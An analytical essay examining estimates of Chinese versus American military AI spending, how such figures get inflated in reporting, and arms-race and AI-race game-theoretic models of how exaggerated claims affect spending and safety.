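Acharya and Arnold had no project descriptions for military research. But the ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan higher than the sum of its itemized lines, and earlier scholars had treated such gaps as partly military spending. For their upper estimate, Acharya and Arnold assumed that the whole gap was military, that 60 percent of it went to research, and that up to 10 percent of that research money went to AI.

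| Chinese public research spending, 2018 | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Civilian applied research and development | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military research | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

Acharya and Arnold ask readers to take only orders of magnitude from these figures. They have low to moderate confidence that the total was a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it was not tens of billions. Their greater confidence in the second claim makes sense, because civilian and military research spending together came to at most about $90 billion, and even $20 billion for AI would have been more than a fifth of that. Jamieson's $70 billion would have exceeded the entire civilian research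 budget.

The military row is little more than a guess based on the assumption that the PLA's researchers were about as interested in AI as civilian agencies were. The estimate also covers only 2018, before the boom in large language models, so it cannot refute a claim about Chinese spending in 2026. It is still enough to refute Jamieson's figure if that figure is read as government research money.

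### The $1.6 billion floor

CSET's next estimate used contracts instead of budgets. Of the notices that Fedasiuk and his coauthors collected, 18,354 announced public equipment contracts awarded between April and November 2020. They searched the contract titles for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "robot", and got 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the public contracts.

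To estimate spending from the contracts, they needed the size of the PLA's equipment budget. China last published this in 2017, when equipment took 41 percent of military spending. The same share of the 2021 budget of $209 billion is about $86 billion, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion. They call this a minimum because public contracts leave out classified programs and most research.

But the 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, and the estimate applies it to money. The two shares would be similar if AI contracts were about as large on average as other contracts. But if a military signed two AI contracts for $240,000 each and 98 other contracts for $10 million each, AI would make up 2 percent of the contracts and 0.05 percent of the money. The PLA's public contracts range from toilet seats to finished combat drones, and its equipment budget also pays for warships, so the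 two shares could easily be very different.

The contract prices suggest that the gap is large. Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price, for a total of $49 million and an average of $240,000. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, apparently a typo for 0.35 billion.) If the other 138 cost the same on average, public AI contracts were worth about $82 million over eight months, or a little over $120 million a year. The remaining $1.5 billion or so of the floor is an inference about contracts that nobody outside China has seen.

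That inference may well be right, since a military does not usually publish its most important AI programs. But the $1.6 billion is a rough central guess that could be too high or too low, so it isn't a floor on spending.

Fedasiuk and his coauthors combined their floor with the 2019 estimate's upper figure for military research to get a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, and concluded that Chinese spending was "likely on par" with American. The low end covers equipment purchases, based on contracts from 2020, while the high end covers research in 2018. A military that spent both amounts would spend $4.3 billion.

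The American figures have a similar problem. The budget analyses they cite put Pentagon spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese figure includes autonomy, as they acknowledge in a note, so it should be compared with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The Chinese range is $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, which suggests an American lead, although parity remains possible with estimates this rough. One can find that China spends more only by leaving out American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems.

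### From a floor to "matching the Pentagon"

The study qualified its figures carefully, but its summary also said that PLA investment in AI was "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". A November 2021 Breaking Defense article by the same writers said the two countries were investing "about the same amount", in the low billions of dollars a year. The article called this an estimate, but did not call it a minimum in that sentence.

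Journalists went further than the study. The South China Morning Post reported that China could be spending "as much or even more" than the United States on military AI, and National Defense magazine omitted the word "likely" from its headline, *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*. The South China Morning Post also misreported the study's finding on restrictions. The study found that American export controls and sanctions named only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers (8 percent), but the article said that 22 suppliers were not under restrictions.

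Two years after the study, the figure was also no longer presented as a minimum. When the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research for fiscal 2024, Parham Eftekhari of the CyberRisk Alliance told Fox News that this would put the United States near China, which was reportedly spending "about $1.6 billion" on developing military AI. The study had estimated equipment purchases, but its figure was now described as development spending and compared with an American budget request. Eftekhari warned that public estimates of Chinese spending were unverified, "but we should assume China and the U.S. are in a race".

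The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted the CSET study by name but credited its finding that Beijing's spending matches the Pentagon's to "Reports from China". A reader would think China had admitted this, although the estimate was American.

Corrections get some attention too. The South China Morning Post devoted a full article, *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, to the 2019 estimate and presented it alongside Jamieson's forecast. But an estimate of "between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars, with very low certainty" doesn't fit into a headline, unlike the claim that China matches the Pentagon.

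The method behind the floor also allows the figure to grow without any new information about AI. In December 2026, CBS News reported the Long Term Strategy Group's estimate that China bought $158 billion of equipment of every kind in 2024. Taking 1.9 percent of that total would give about $3 billion for AI, nearly double the old floor, but the percentage would still come from contracts signed in 2020.

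### Later counts of Chinese purchases

In 2023 CSET compared Chinese and American contracts from the same eight months of 2020. Its researchers found 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts, and concluded that the two militaries were giving "comparable levels of attention" to similar uses of AI, above all autonomous vehicles and intelligence work. Contract counts can support this claim about attention, which is more modest than a claim about spending. The researchers warned that the pandemic had disrupted purchasing in those months and that the two procurement systems differ greatly.

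The earlier study found 343 Chinese contracts in that period, almost three times as many. A stricter definition of AI or a smaller set of buyers could explain the difference. Either way, the floor depends heavily on such choices. With 119 contracts instead of 343 and everything else unchanged, the $1.6 billion would be about $560 million.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using language models to help sort them. The 2,090 awards that listed a price were worth $535.5 million in total. If the rest cost the same on average, all the awards would total about $730 million, or $365 million a year. Their definition of AI-related work was again broad and included virtual reality and smart manufacturing. They didn't use the contract figures to estimate all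 military AI spending. They say the data leaves out classified documents and almost certainly understates what the PLA buys.

The study also measures growth by comparing May to December of each year, because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16. Their value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. That is faster than China's military budget was growing but far from a doubling, and a change in what the PLA chooses to publish could produce the same increase. The 2020 figure of $49 million is not a sound baseline for measuring growth, because the two studies searched different records in different ways.

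The most recent of these studies, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. In these notices, a military describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The study found that the PLA was looking for AI to speed up decisions, combine data from many sensors and help with targeting. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence of spending, because a military can ask for something that no company can build, or decide not to buy it.

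None of the studies establishes how much the PLA spends on AI. The public contracts add up to a few hundred million dollars a year, but the true amount could be many times larger. The claim that China "matches" the Pentagon was a defensible guess about 2020 if one ignored American spending on drones. It is not evidence about 2026, because both countries' programs have changed greatly since then.

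### The Pentagon's drone budget

American figures can mislead in the same way. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon unit that took over Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones. Its budget was $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. TechRepublic's *New Pentagon Plan Would Pour $54B Into Drones, AI Combat Systems* (2026) describes the request as an escalation in the race to bring AI into combat.

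Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026) puts the request at $53.6 billion, which would pay for making and buying drones, training their operators, and a logistics network to keep them running. The group's old budget is a poor baseline for that request, because the military services have done all of these things for years under other budget lines.

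A better baseline is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems of all kinds in fiscal 2026. If all of that work moved to the group, it would make up about a quarter of the new request. The other $41 billion would be new money, and spending on autonomy would have grown fourfold rather than 240-fold. The true increase could be smaller if the group also took on training and upkeep that the $13.4 billion didn't cover, or larger if some drone programs stayed with the services.

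Relabeling explains most of the 240-fold ratio but not most of the money, since even a fourfold increase in one year is enormous. The increase is still only a request, and Congress decides how much of it becomes spending. A Chinese official who announced that America had multiplied its robot-warfare budget by 240 would badly mislead his audience, even though he would be quoting real documents.

### Targets, plans and funds

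China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of building a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030. That figure measures what companies sell, mostly to customers other than the government, but people often repeat it as a plan to spend $150 billion. Sales and spending can also differ widely. Rhodium found that revenue from the AI labs of the 13 companies it surveyed covers less than 8 percent of what those companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year.

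The consultancy McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* lists $15 billion for Chinese quantum research. This is a total of announced government funding, not a yearly budget or a record of what Beijing has paid out. It can hardly be a yearly figure, since all Chinese public spending on basic research came to $9.4 billion in 2018. Spread over five years, the total would be $3 billion a year, and over ten years $1.5 billion. The American government spent roughly $1 billion a year on quantum research in the early 2020s. Comparing the Chinese total with one year of American spending suggests that China outspends the United States 15 to 1, but the real ratio may be 3 to 1 or less.

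A newer claim may come from a similar mistake. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told lawmakers in 2026 that China was investing "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing for AI, the Lokmat Times reported, and called the competition an emerging arms race. He may have meant a Chinese plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers, which Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The plan covers five years, so it averages $59 billion a year, less than half of what Rhodium expects the 13 companies to spend in 2026.

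The largest figures come from government guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts in some of its own money, seeks much more from companies and private investors, and buys shares in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand of these funds, with targets totaling over $1.7 trillion and about $584 billion committed.

Acharya and Arnold estimated how much Chinese guidance funds might invest in AI in a year. They picked 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology, with combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, and at that rate these 48 would have raised at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, as China's unusually fast semiconductor fund did, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. On generous assumptions about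 AI's share, $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI businesses. Quoting the $628 billion as China's AI spending would therefore overstate the funds' AI investment that year by about 80 times or more.

They also excluded this money from their research total, because a company that sells shares to a fund may spend the proceeds on offices or salespeople. Much of the money went to established companies and industrial parks.

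According to a later estimate of past investments, Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms from 2000 to 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. That average is close to the top of the 2018 range, but Beijing began to promote guidance funds only around 2014. If all the money had been invested from 2014 to 2023, the average would be $18.4 billion a year, far above that range. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the later one counts all the money invested in AI firms, while the earlier one is meant to count only AI-related activity. Even the higher average is much less than American companies invest in AI.

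### How to check a technology spending claim

Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, found that China had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much of the money was being spent, who was providing it and who was receiving it. Those questions apply to any technology. Together with the mistakes described above, they suggest a procedure:

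1. Find out what the figure counts. It could be research, purchases, investment in companies or an industry's sales. If it covers whole drones or data centers, the figure for the other country should too.
2. Find out who pays: the military, the central government, local governments or private companies.
3. Check whether the money is a plan or an outlay. Targets, announcements and budget requests all come before spending, and some never lead to any.
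4. Find the period and divide by the number of years. If most of the money falls in a few of those years, say so.
5. Check the price basis. A figure in dollars depends on whether someone used the market exchange rate, purchasing power or American prices.
6. Go back to the original source, and look for words such as "at least", "up to" or "likely" that later versions dropped.
7. Compare the figure with something physical, such as contracts signed, chips installed or machines in use.

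In March 2025 the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, announced that China would invest 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in robotics and other advanced industries. The whole sum has been cited as China's spending on robotics.

The money is for a venture capital fund, which will invest in companies rather than buy robots. The fund also covers AI, quantum technology and hydrogen energy, so robotics will get only part of it. Much of the capital is supposed to come from local governments and private investors. If the fund raises a third of its target, the share guidance funds had raised by 2018, it will have $46 billion.

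Spreading the fund's target over its planned 20 years changes the comparison most. The full target comes to $6.9 billion a year, and a third of it to $2.3 billion a year, for all of the fund's technologies together. These figures use the market exchange rate, at which 1 trillion yuan is about $138 billion. The same sum would be about $108 billion at the World Bank's rate for machinery and about $238 billion at its economy-wide rate.

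The original source is a press conference at which the head of China's main planning agency said the fund was expected to *attract* nearly 1 trillion yuan. "Invest" is a stronger word than "attract", and "is spending" is stronger than both.

Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, by the federation's count, and American factories about 34,000. China built its large lead in factory robots before the fund existed, mostly with companies' own money. The installation figures are better evidence for a warning about Chinese robotics than the $138 billion. The best public evidence on military robots is thinner. In the 2021 study, 121 of the 343 contracts were for autonomous vehicles, mainly drones, and public AI contracts were typically small.

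## What theory predicts about spending claims

For most of a century, scholars have modeled how governments react to their rivals' military spending. They disagree about who reacts and how strongly. In some models, a big enough exaggeration of a rival's spending leads governments to spend less.

### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). No world government protects states from one another, so a state that fears attack acquires more power. This makes its neighbors less secure, and they prepare for the worst by arming too. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can start even if no state wants to conquer another.

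In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States often can't protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Jervis identified two variables that affect when one state's safety comes at another's expense.

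Whether a build-up continues depends partly on the balance between offense and defense. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis proposed measuring the balance by how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the amount is less than a dollar, the state can restore its security with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it. The rival's next reaction will be smaller still, and the build-up will die out.

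The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only security can show its intentions by building forts, which cannot be used to invade. A state that plans an attack has to buy tanks or bombers first, which gives its neighbors some warning. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
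|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all sides can be fairly secure |
| Easy to tell apart | No dilemma, but attacks can succeed; there is some warning | Safest |

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a stronger offense doesn't always leave states worse off. In their model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, worst somewhere in the middle, and somewhat better again when offense is very strong.

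Drones are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis faced a similar problem with antitank missiles. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts thought that $20,000 missiles able to destroy half-million-dollar tanks had given defense the advantage again, but later studies cast doubt on this. Small attack drones resemble those missiles because they are cheap and good at destroying vehicles that an attacker has to bring into the open. Long-range drones, however, can hit airfields and factories far behind the front, and the missiles that shoot them down often cost much more. Range helps a little in telling offensive drones from defensive ones, since a drone that flies ten kilometers is no threat to a distant capital. But an invading army can use short-range drones too, just as Egypt attacked under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles in 1973.

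AI is harder still to classify. Software that finds targets for a coastal missile battery can also find them for a bomber. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. It also reports a dispute over whether AI favors attack or defense. Some analysts expect it to help attackers, for instance by locating the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear weapons, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Military AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but its column depends on whether it favors attack or defense, which nobody knows.

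What governments believe about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the actual balance. Before 1914 most European leaders thought offense had a great advantage, so they kept military budgets high and prepared to strike first. When war came, trenches and machine guns favored the defense instead.

A claim about total spending doesn't show whether the weapons bought are better suited to defense or attack, which is information that could ease the security dilemma. The $158 billion China spent on equipment in 2024 could have gone mostly to coastal missiles or mostly to landing ships, which would threaten Taiwan far more. People who hear only the total can't tell which, and may assume the more threatening one.

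Jervis also thought that talk could change what counts as strength. In the 1970s, some Americans argued that the United States had to match the number of Soviet warheads even if it could already retaliate against any attack, because allies would see a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness. Jervis replied that foreign governments learned what mattered largely from the American debate. He doubted that anyone would have judged the two countries by their stockpiles if American officials had kept saying that extra warheads were useless. He did not test this argument, but by the same reasoning, officials who treat a military budget as a measure of strength may teach others to do so.

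### Spirals and deterrence

In 1903 a British army memorandum recommended building a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Jervis points out that it did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

According to the spiral model, fear and misreading increase hostility between states that mainly want security. In Jervis's account, a government knows that its own weapons are for protection and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government sees no innocent reason for it and concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

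In the deterrence model, strength holds back an aggressive rival and restraint encourages it. The usual example is British policy toward Hitler. Many British leaders believed that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, so they treated Germany as a country with limited grievances. Jervis, a leading theorist of spirals, wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

Both models can explain the same events. If China buys more missiles after the United States buys more ships, Beijing may be afraid, or it may still want to take Taiwan and need more missiles to do it. China's response to a US slowdown would be better evidence. But a government that believes the deterrence model will be reluctant to try slowing down, because it could lose a war if that turned out to be a mistake.

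Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model. States that want only security can end up in a spiral even when they all act rationally, because they cannot be sure of each other's motives. The size of the dilemma depends on Jervis's two variables, so how well the spiral model fits varies by time and place. It fits best when the rival mainly wants security and its weapons would work as well for attack as for defense. The deterrence model fits when the rival would pursue territory or influence even if it felt safe.

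The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a state could tell whether a rival is peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful state can make a concession that an aggressor would refuse to make, such as giving up weapons needed for an invasion. Such concessions can be risky, however. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defense has the advantage, every state buys defensive weapons, so owning them reveals little about a state's motives and only a large concession will convince its rivals. On this argument, states would struggle to reassure each other about military AI, because its offensive and defensive uses are so hard to separate.

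The two models also differ on which errors in a spending claim do the most harm. Under the deterrence model, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous because it leaves a country unprepared. Under the spiral model, an estimate that is too high is worse, and even an accurate one can do damage if the response to it frightens the rival. Jervis thought that extra weapons can leave a country less safe, and that statesmen who don't understand the security dilemma typically see only the financial cost. People who prefer high estimates often make this mistake when they think of them as insurance.

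### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the spiral as a pair of equations. Adding a factor for each side's beliefs gives:

dx/dt = k·m·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·n·x − b·y + h

In these equations, x and y are the two sides' yearly military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which it changes. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own forces restrains it. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead each side to arm even against an unarmed rival. The added factors m and n equal 1 when a side estimates its rival's spending correctly and 1.5 when it overestimates by 50 percent.

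Suppose k and l are 0.3, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are 20. Spending stops changing when the right-hand sides equal zero. With accurate beliefs, this means 0.5x = 0.3y + 20, and because the two rivals have the same parameters, both settle at 100.

| Beliefs about the rival's spending | First side settles at | Second side settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 100 | 100 |
| First side overestimates by 50 percent | 165 | 139 |
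| Both overestimate by 50 percent | 400 | 400 |
| Both overestimate by 67 percent or more | No stable level | No stable level |

Spending jumps because each side's increase prompts another by its rival. With accurate beliefs, each side eventually adds 60 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends (0.3 divided by 0.5). The rival adds 36 cents in reply, and the increases keep getting smaller. If both sides overestimate each other's spending by 50 percent, each adds 90 cents per dollar, and the increases shrink much more slowly. If they overestimate by about 67 percent, each adds a full dollar, so the increases never shrink.

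An error of 50 percent is realistic, since Eaglen's estimate of $711 billion for China's 2022 military budget is about 50 percent above the top of the Costs of War range for that year.

In the second row of the table, only one side is mistaken, yet its well-informed rival also ends up spending 39 percent more. The rival is responding to real weapons, so correcting its beliefs would not help. In the model, correcting the mistaken side's beliefs returns both sides' spending to 100.

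The model also predicts how fast spending grows. If both sides start at 100 and begin to overestimate by 50 percent, each spends 400 − 300e^(−0.05t) after t years. Spending grows by 15 percent in the first year and by more than 10 percent in each of the first three, which is above Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Growth slows each year, and after ten years each side spends about 218.

Race framing may work through a different part of the equations, the grievance term g. Talk of winners and losers could raise g by making the rival seem more hostile, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the rival's budget. If g rises from 20 to 30 on one side, that side's spending settles at 131 and the other's at 119. Spending settles only if k·m·l·n is smaller than a·b, so grievances can raise the level at which it settles but can never make the system unstable. False beliefs can make it unstable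 by raising m and n. A fall in a or b can too, because it means that cost holds the two sides back less.

Richardson's equations set no limit on what a country can afford, so spending in the unstable case grows without end. The two sides react mechanically and never plan ahead. The model gives them nothing to win or defend, so lower spending always looks better and deterrence has no role. They also don't learn, whereas a real intelligence agency would probably revise an estimate that kept failing. Jervis thought the theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when budgets did react sharply, and he attributed this to the widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. Other periods may be different, and the coefficients used here are invented, so real ones would have to be estimated statistically.

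### Why claims of parity may matter most

In Richardson's model, a bigger exaggeration always produces a bigger response, but contest theory predicts that it can produce a smaller one. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning a prize is its share of the total spending. A side that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). If it values the prize at V, it does best by spending √(V·y) − y.

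For a side that values the prize at 100, this gives:

| What it thinks the rival spends | What it should spend |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

Two rivals that both value the prize at 100 will each spend 25. If one side still values it at 100 but its rival values it at 25, the first side spends 16 and the rival spends 4. If the rival values it at 400, the first side again spends 16, while the rival spends 64. A side gains little from spending more when it is far ahead, because it will probably win anyway, or when it is far behind, because it will probably still lose.

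A false claim of parity therefore has the largest effect. If the rival really spends 4 but a government believes it spends 25, the government will raise its own spending from 16 to 25, or by 56 percent. A larger exaggeration works less well, and a government that believed the rival spent 100 would give up. By this logic, claiming that China is matching the Pentagon's spending would do more to raise US spending than claiming that China is far ahead.

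In his $4 trillion post, Trump used the second kind of claim to ask for a bigger budget. Perhaps nobody expected Congress to take the number literally. The contest model may also describe national defense poorly. A company can drop out of a patent contest and lose only the patent, but a country that stops defending itself may lose much more, so it has reason to keep spending even when far behind.

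How the rival responds depends on who is stronger. Suppose again that the government raises its spending from 16 to 25. A weak rival that values the prize at 25 now does best by spending nothing, as in the deterrence model. A strong rival that values it at 400 raises its spending from 64 to 75, as in the spiral model. A rival at exact parity barely reacts to a small change. If its opponent goes from 25 to 30, its best reply falls only from 25 to 24.8.

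China is the weaker side in total military spending, at 36 to 38 percent of the American level by Fravel and colleagues' count, but the two countries' equipment purchases were roughly equal in 2024. The contest model would thus predict that a larger American total discourages China a little, and that competition is fiercest over equipment. But the model treats the value of the prize as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that an American build-up could convince Beijing that more was at stake.

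### What rivals know about each other's progress

Competitors racing to develop a new technology can also speed up by taking fewer safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster for everyone.

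Two other quantities matter. One is the range of skill. If it is 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions. The other is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
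|---|---|---|---|
| Skill range 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill range 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill range 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. When all teams know each other's skill, the danger comes from close races. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its safety below the leader's by more than the skill gap. The leader can therefore keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance.

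Under the same formula, a false claim of parity could increase risk even if no budget rises. If the leader is 0.9 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.3, it will needlessly accept a 70 percent risk.

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team that is behind might still make the discovery first. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning; at 10 it gives 73 percent, and at 50 more than 99 percent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work.

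Knowledge of rivals' capabilities looks better in models that include luck. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut back on safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own capabilities.

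These results concern accurate information. A claim that wrongly puts two distant rivals close together creates the danger of a close race, when accurate information would have reassured them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which overestimating a rival leads a state to invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Their historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which the United States continued partly out of fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

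The size of the gap also matters in other models. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap. An inflated claim about the laggard's spending could therefore spoil a bargain that would have worked.

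### How a hawk's message can provoke conflict

In all these models, a claim works by changing what a government believes about its rival. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, show that a public message can cause conflict even if it contains no information about the rival.

Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as buying weapons, or a dovish one, such as holding back. Being hawkish lowers a leader's payoff by c, an amount only he knows. A hawk who faces a dove gains µ, and a dove who faces a hawk loses d. If a leader thinks his rival will be hawkish with probability p, his net gain from being hawkish is µ − c + (d − µ)p.

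The leader's response to a rival's hawkishness depends on whether d is larger than µ. If µ is 2, d is 6 and c is 3, the leader prefers to be hawkish when p is above 25 percent, so fear of the rival makes him hawkish. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If instead µ is 6, d is 2 and c is 5, he prefers to be hawkish when p is *below* 25 percent, because he wants to exploit a weak rival and backs down from a strong one. These actions are called strategic substitutes.

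Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist in A's country who wants A to be hawkish and knows A's costs. He can only make a public statement. With complements, he speaks up only when A is a moderate who would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if frightened. B knows this, so when B hears the statement he expects A to become a hawk and almost always becomes one himself. A expects this reaction and becomes a hawk too, so the statement causes a conflict that neither wanted.

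The extremist does harm even when he says nothing. B can then infer that A is not an easily frightened moderate and is more likely to be a committed hawk, so B becomes more hawkish than he would be if there were no extremist. Both leaders are worse off because the extremist exists, however hawkish they are.

The leaders might try to agree to ignore the provocation, but their promises would mean little, because each wants the other to be dovish whatever he plans to do himself. Domestic politics can make the problem worse. In one version of the model, B becomes more popular if he responds firmly to a provocation. If this reward is large enough, provocations always occur when A is a moderate, and no peaceful agreement can hold.

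The model implies that a senator could alarm Beijing by saying that China outspends the United States, even if everyone in both capitals knew that this was false, because Chinese planners would learn something about where Washington was heading. They would then be reacting to the statement itself, before the Pentagon bought anything. But the model assumes that the speaker knows how his own leader will react, and that everybody knows what the speaker wants. These assumptions may hold for a president's close adviser, but hardly for a think tank or a newspaper.

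With strategic substitutes the results reverse, so a pacifist has influence and a hawkish extremist has none. The pacifist's protest makes his own leader more dovish and the rival more hawkish, as hawks have long said peace movements do.

Whether arms decisions are complements or substitutes may differ between two sides of the same conflict, as it does between the stronger and weaker sides in the Tullock contest. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

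A laboratory test supports the general idea but not the detailed mechanism. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had a third player with private information send a public message to two players in conflict. Hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely, and dovish messages made them less likely. But senders did not choose their messages strategically, and the other players responded in much the same way whatever the sender stood to gain. They seem to have used the message as a cue for what everyone else would do. If people in real conflicts behave this way, an audience may follow a claim even when it knows the speaker profits from it.

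### Does self-interest favor restraint?

Much of the recent debate is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The usual argument for racing is that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true only if governments think losing control of the technology would not be much worse than losing the race.

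In their model, two states each either race or pause. Pausing is safe, while racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A catastrophe hurts both states, whichever one caused it. A simplified version with invented odds illustrates the argument. Two equally capable states value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 80 percent.

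- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is better only if C is below 1.5.
- If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C. Racing is better if C is below 7.5.

Both states race when C is below 1.5 and pause when it is above 7.5. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues build on an earlier paper by Katzke and Futerman, who believe the real situation falls in this middle range.

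The incentive to race also depends on how close the two states are. Suppose one state is far ahead and racing would raise its chance of winning only from 95 to 99 percent. It does better to pause even if C is zero, because the small gain doesn't justify a 15 percent chance of ruining its own victory. If it wrongly believed its rival was level, it would race whenever C was below 1.5. The state that is behind has less reason for caution. If racing while the leader pauses would raise its chance from 5 to 15 percent, it will race unless C is above about 3.4. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the pressure to race is greatest near parity, and that the state behind may race while the leader pauses.

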